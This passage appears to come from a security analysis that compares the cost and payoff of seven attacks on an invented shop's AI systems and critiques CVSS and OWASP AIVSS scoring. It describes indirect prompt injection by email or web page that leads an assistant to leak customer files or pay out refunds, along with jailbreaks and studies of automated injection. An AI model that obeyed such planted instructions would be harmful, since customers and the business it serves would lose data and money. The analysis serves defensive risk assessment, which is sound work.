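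Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, worries that companies will respond by adding approval steps and other controls. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it differs in every run, and that heavy restrictions also make an agent less able to find and repair its own weaknesses. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. That works for a mistake the company can undo, such as a wrongly edited file, but not for a contract that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

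## Which attack is cheapest against one and the same company?

Published costs and success rates come from different systems and victims, so they don't show which attack would be cheapest against any one of them. An invented company makes the comparison easier. It is an online shop with three AI systems:

- A support assistant runs on a hosted model that charges $50 per million output tokens. It answers customers by chat and email, reads web pages to check deliveries, and can look up one customer's file at a time.
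- An open model, which anyone may download, runs on a rented server for the staff. Nobody has set up a login.
- A fine-tuned classifier decides which orders to hold as possible fraud.

Anyone can use the chat without an account, and the shop has no spending cap.

### Seven attacks on the shop

In the table, M marks a cell based on a measurement or a documented case, always from another system. J marks a judgement, which a reader with better information should replace.

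| Attack | Access needed | Skill | Attacker's cost | Chance per attempt | Attacker's payoff | Who pays | How soon noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the assistant's API key | A leaked copy of the key (M) | Low (M) | Ten minutes (M), or $5 (J) | 1% to 10% (J) | $180 to $49,200 in resale (M) | The shop (M) | 2 days to 3 weeks (M) |
| Using the open server | Its address (M) | Low (M) | Almost nothing (J) | Near 100% without a login (J) | A few dollars a day (J) | The shop, in lost capacity (J) | When it slows down (J) |
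| Copying the fraud classifier's file | A break-in or an insider (J) | High (J) | Hundreds of dollars or more (J) | Below 10% (J) | Better-aimed fraud (J) | The shop (J) | Perhaps never (J) |
| Exhausting the assistant | The chat window (M) | Low (M) | 0 to 44 cents (M) | High (M) | No money (J) | The shop, up to $1.64 an answer (M) | At the next bill or alert (J) |
| Evading the fraud classifier | The ability to place an order (J) | Low to medium (M) | The price of test orders (J) | Up to 33% (M) | $50 to $500 in goods (J) | The shop or a bank (J) | Weeks later, when a cardholder complains (J) |
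| Injecting instructions by email | The shop's email address (M) | Low with ready-made tools (J) | 1 to 50 cents (J) | 0.1% to 8.5% (M, adjusted by J) | $1 to $50 per customer file (J) | The customers and the shop (J) | Perhaps never (J) |
| Jailbreaking the assistant | The chat window (M) | Low (M) | A few minutes (J) | 4.3%, or 78.5% over several turns (M) | Amusement or a screenshot (J) | The shop's reputation (J) | When someone posts it (J) |

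Distillation is missing from this comparison because the hosted model belongs to its provider and anyone can download the open model. The fraud classifier is the only model worth stealing from the shop.

Nearly all the payoffs are judgements, because thieves don't publish what they earn. Only the payoff for a stolen key is based on reported losses. The lower figure is based on the smallest loss that OpenCode users reported, $449, and the assumption that a reseller gets 40% of the list price. The upper figure is based on the Mexican developers' $82,000 loss and an assumed 60%. These percentages match the discounts that silver.inc offered.

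The ten minutes come from an experiment by a contributor to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The contributor installed TruffleHog, a free program that searches code for secrets, and was soon using someone else's access to the model-hosting site Hugging Face. But the contributor used the first working key that turned up. The chance that one particular shop has leaked its key is much lower than the chance of finding any working key, and 1% to 10% is only a guess.

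An injection takes very little computing. In *AutoPI* (2026), programs that write injections automatically used between 0.6 and 14.4 seconds of graphics processor time per attempt on one standard set of tests. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the slowest program costs 1.2 cents per attempt, not counting the target agent's own computing. Rashidi's *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports 460 trials against small, older models, which cost under $0.36 in total. The table's estimate goes up to 50 cents because an attacker also needs email accounts and some time.

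Hiring skilled people to attack a model can also be cheap, at least in a contest. Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 in prizes and collected 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.63 per attack. The contestants may also have competed for fun or reputation, so a criminal might have to pay more.

### What an attacker can expect to gain

An attacker who thinks like an investor would compare the attacks by expected gain:

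*G* = *n* × (*p* × *V* − *c*)

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, *V* is the payoff from a success, *c* is the cost of an attempt, and *n* is the number of attempts possible before someone notices and stops them. The comparison below covers three of the attacks and uses ranges instead of single values.

| | Stolen key | Indirect injection | Resource exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | A search of public code | An email | A prompt in the chat |
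| Chance (*p*) | 1% to 10% | 0.125% to 8.5% | Near 100% |
| Payoff (*V*) | $180 to $49,200 | $1 to $50 | $0 |
| Cost (*c*) | $5 | $0.01 to $0.50 | $0.44 at most, once |
| Attempts (*n*) | 1 | 20 to 1,000 | Thousands |
| Expected gain (*G*) | −$3 to $4,915 | −$10 to $4,240 | −$0.44 to $0 |

We count one attempt for the key because a second search of the same code would find the same things. For the injection, the higher chance is the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the late-2025 contest. The lower chance is the 0.5% measured for Claude Opus 4.5, halved once in case the assistant never reads the email and again in case the data can't get out.

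The ranges for the key and the injection have nearly equal upper ends, so we can't tell from the ranges alone which is more profitable. Accounting for two further facts would shift the ranges far in opposite directions.

The first concerns the resale price. The $30-a-month proxy earned perhaps $18 a day while using up to $10,800 of computing. At the same return per stolen dollar, a thief would get about $137 for the $82,000, and the upper end for the key would fall from $4,915 to about $9. The victim's bill can therefore be hundreds of times the thief's income.

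The second is practice, since an attacker who knew which model the shop uses could rehearse on a private account first. Zhou and colleagues describe a method that can identify which of 42 model versions an application uses in only eight exchanges, with over 95% accuracy. The contest's repeat tests make a 50% success rate plausible after such practice, which would raise the upper end for the injection to about $25,000.

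Prompt injection still works against newer models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to fool when Argon was also the attacker. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the full budget. A weaker attacker with 25 queries found injections for 6 of 80 tasks against Gemini Flash 3.6, which Google had surrounded with further defences.

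If the shop moved its assistant to the self-hosted server to save money, the injection would probably get easier. *IterInject* (2026) tested a program that rewrites injections when they fail, using 248 cases for each of four models. The program succeeded in 35% of cases against GLM-5.1, 60% against MiniMax-M2.7, 65% against Qwen3.5-27B and 96% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Successful attacks took three tries on average, and stealing data took fewer tries than making the agent do direct harm.

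Counting failed attempts favours the key, because one search of public code can cover thousands of companies. The search then costs close to nothing per company, and the lower end of the range rises from −$3 to about $1.80. An attacker can spread the cost of an injection in a similar way by planting it on a web page. *AgentCanary* (2026) calls indirect injection cheaper and more resilient than direct injection, because text planted once can affect every agent that reads it. However, the attacker has less control over when an agent reads the page. In one of Rashidi's tests, injections succeeded 60% of the time in the first tool result and never in the fourth or fifth, partly because the agent had often finished its task by then.

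A thief who wants money would therefore try the key first, because looking for it takes so little effort. The thief has no reason to overload the assistant unless somebody pays for the attack.

### Why CVSS gives a different order

The CVSS exploitability metrics put resource exhaustion ahead of the stolen key. An older version of the standard makes this easy to see, because it turns the four metrics into a single number. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the formula:

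exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Easier attacks get a larger number on each of the four metrics, so no attack can score higher than one rated easiest on all four.

| Attack | Vector | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Place by CVSS | Place by upper expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | Network | Low | None | None | First | Third |
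| Indirect injection | Network | Low or High | None | None or Passive | Tied for first, or lower | Second |
| Stolen key | Network | Low | Low | None | Below exhaustion | First |

Exhaustion ranks first because the chat is open to everyone and accepts long-running prompts as normal. The attack with a stolen key scores lower because CVSS counts the access the key gives as a privilege, although a thief may find the key in ten minutes. An injection ties with exhaustion if both of its uncertain metrics are set to the easier value.

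The orders differ because none of the exploitability metrics measures what the attacker gains. CVSS measures impact separately, but only as harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under the version 3.1 formula, a flaw with no such impact scores zero overall, however easy it is to exploit. A thief who runs up $82,000 on the shop's account without reading its data or interrupting its service would cause none of these harms. An assessor could avoid the zero by arguing that the theft uses up the shop's quota, but the score would then reflect a side effect of the theft rather than the financial loss.

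A spending cap wouldn't change the score either. According to NVD, the database's base scores describe a flaw's innate characteristics and leave out its effect on a particular organisation, so the shop would have to account for that effect itself.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has proposed a scoring system for AI agents, the AIVSS, which starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8 rates ten characteristics as absent (0), partial (0.5) or full (1). They include autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and the ability to change its own instructions. If *C* is the CVSS score and *F* the sum of the ten ratings, then

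AIVSS = [*C* + (10 − *C*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*] × *R*.

The threat multiplier *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor *R* ranges from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

In OWASP's closest example to an injection, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the ten ratings add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which brings the final score to 7.1. OWASP recommends that the owner restrict the agent rather than patch the flaw, which is sound advice for injections that no patch can fully prevent.

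The 2.1 score looks too low because OWASP rates user interaction as Active when it should be None. OWASP chose Active because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant, but the metric measures what a victim must do, and here the attacker acts alone.

The shop's assistant is less powerful than the one in the example. It sends replies without approval and takes orders in ordinary language (1 each), and it partly has five of the other characteristics (0.5 each), for a total of 4.5. With the same CVSS score of 2.1, its AIVSS score is 5.5. Letting it pay refunds would raise the tools rating from 0.5 to 1 and the final score only to 5.9. A careful assessor would also raise the CVSS part, because the possible damage is greater, but the uplift increases only slightly, even though the ability to pay refunds could matter more to a thief than anything else in the example.

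The formula also narrows the range of scores. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores run only from 7.1 to 10.0. Seven of the ten fall in the Critical band, and OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so the scores don't show which of the seven to fix first. Mansour Bahar and Wazan found similar clustering in DREAD, an older scheme that rates damage and four other factors. Most of the damage ratings for their 56 attacks on language models were 7, 8 or 9 out of 10.

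OWASP's threat multiplier gives a demonstrated attack nearly the same weight as one in progress, because attackers can copy an injection without programming and can use AI to turn a description into a working attack. This reasoning shows that such attacks are easy, but not that attackers carry them out. Khodayari and colleagues found hardly any attempts at data theft on public web pages, long after researchers had shown that such attacks work.

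The mitigation factor cannot go below 0.67, a value OWASP calls provisional, so strong defences can remove at most a third of the score. If the shop cut off the assistant's access to customer files, nobody could steal them through the assistant, but the mitigation factor alone would still leave a score of 3.7.

AIVSS hardly applies to a stolen key. The thief sends requests directly to the provider rather than through the assistant, so the assistant's autonomy and memory make no difference. AIVSS also doesn't cover the fraud classifier, which isn't an agent.

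### Changing one condition at a time

The next table shows the upper end of the expected gain after a single change to the shop or the attacker, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Change | Stolen key | Indirect injection | Resource exhaustion | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,915 | $4,240 | $0 | Key, narrowly |
| Logins on the chat and the server | $4,915 | $4,240 | $0 | Key, narrowly |
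| Assistant may refund up to $200 | $4,915 | $16,990 | $0 | Injection |
| Spending cap of $500 a month | $25 | $4,240 | $0 | Injection |
| Attacker is a rival laboratory | $8,195 | Little | $0 | Key |
| Attacker is an activist, who counts the shop's loss as gain | $8,195 | Depends on what leaks | $23,600 a day | Exhaustion |

Requiring a login on the server stops outsiders from using the exposed model for free, which was the easiest attack. It doesn't stop a thief with a valid API key or a stranger who sends a crafted email. Requiring a login for the chat makes it a little harder to exhaust the service, because the attacker needs accounts.

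Logins may also lead some attackers to choose other targets. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) describes an AI agent that breaks into networks on a fixed computing budget. The agent scores each machine, subtracts a penalty for the computing it has already used there, and attacks the machine with the highest positive score. The penalty grows as the budget runs short. An attacker using such an agent would leave a shop that wasted the agent's computing budget, but an attacker who wanted that particular shop's data would not.

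**Payment rights.** If the assistant can send $200 to the attacker and nobody notices for 1,000 emails, the injection ranks far ahead of the key. But shops watch refunds more closely than data lookups. If the accounts department stopped the attack after 100 emails, the injection's upper end would be $1,699 and the key would rank first again.

An attacker who tricks an AI agent into spending money may also receive little of it. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested AI trading agents that read the news. One false story, which cost less than a cent to write, made an agent with $20,000 of buying power place orders worth about $16,000. An attacker who traded ahead of those orders would have made an estimated profit of only about $10 per agent, so a substantial profit would require thousands of agents to read the same story. Each agent's owner, however, could be left with a large unwanted position.

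A spending cap of $500 a month reduces the resale value of the key to at most $300, and the expected gain to $25. It doesn't affect the injection, which uses very few tokens. The shop should test the cap, because thieves have in some cases run up charges beyond one, according to IBM's podcast on LLMjacking.

The cap also makes an outage easier. Without a limit on the length of answers, an attacker who sends ten long-running prompts a minute would use up the $500 in about half an hour, and the assistant would then stop answering until the shop raised the cap or the month ended. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, the same attack would take about 16 hours. The shop needs both the spending cap and the limit on answer length, and an alert that goes off well before spending reaches the cap.

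A rival laboratory that uses a stolen key to collect training data would save the full list price of every answer, so the key is worth more to it than to a reseller. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that competing states can train models at a fraction of the normal cost through "transfer stations", resale services that often run on stolen credentials.

The shop's key alone would still contribute very little, since even $82,000 of usage is about 3% of the estimated $2.4 million query cost of Alibaba's alleged campaign. A laboratory would buy access to a pool of keys, so the shop might be a victim without anyone having targeted it.

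For an **activist** who values the shop's loss, exhaustion moves from last place to first. The shop could reduce that loss by limiting the length of answers or using a cheaper model. Jailbreaking also becomes more attractive, because an embarrassing screenshot takes only a few minutes to produce and can spread widely.

### Do AI agents make break-ins cheaper?

AI agents that search for security flaws could make the file that holds the fraud classifier a more attractive target. Copying the file takes a break-in, and break-ins have needed skilled people. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) cites work in which agents running GPT-4 exploited published flaws for a few dollars each, and notes that attackers can run many agents in parallel. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models can probably do more for the same money.

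Automation probably cuts the cost of break-ins more than that of the other attacks, because break-ins were the most expensive to begin with. If a skilled intruder would charge $1,000 to find a way into the shop's server and an agent does it for $5, the cost falls by 99.5%. Finding a leaked key already takes only ten minutes with a free program, and a prompt that exhausts a model costs cents at most. Injections also get cheaper, as the automated attackers show, but a person could already write one in a few minutes. No published study has compared the fall in cost across all these attacks, so this conclusion rests on their starting prices.

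A lower cost per attempt doesn't guarantee success. The AI-assisted hackers who targeted METR in May 2026 apparently missed a bug in its exposed database interface that an independent security researcher found and reported for a reward. One case is weak evidence of how often agents miss such flaws, but it suggests that defenders benefit from paying for the same kind of search. Even though the campaign failed, METR switched off nearly all its public services while it investigated.

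Cheaper break-ins would affect the shop most by making its API key easier to steal. The key is stored on the server that runs the assistant, so thieves can get it without waiting for a programmer to publish it. Sysdig's first LLMjacking case began with such a break-in. If automated searches raised the upper estimate of the chance of getting the shop's key from 10% to 20% at about the same cost, the upper estimate of the expected gain would also double, to about $9,800. Copying the fraud classifier would become cheaper too, but the thief would still have to use the file to commit fraud successfully, whereas a working key can be sold right away.
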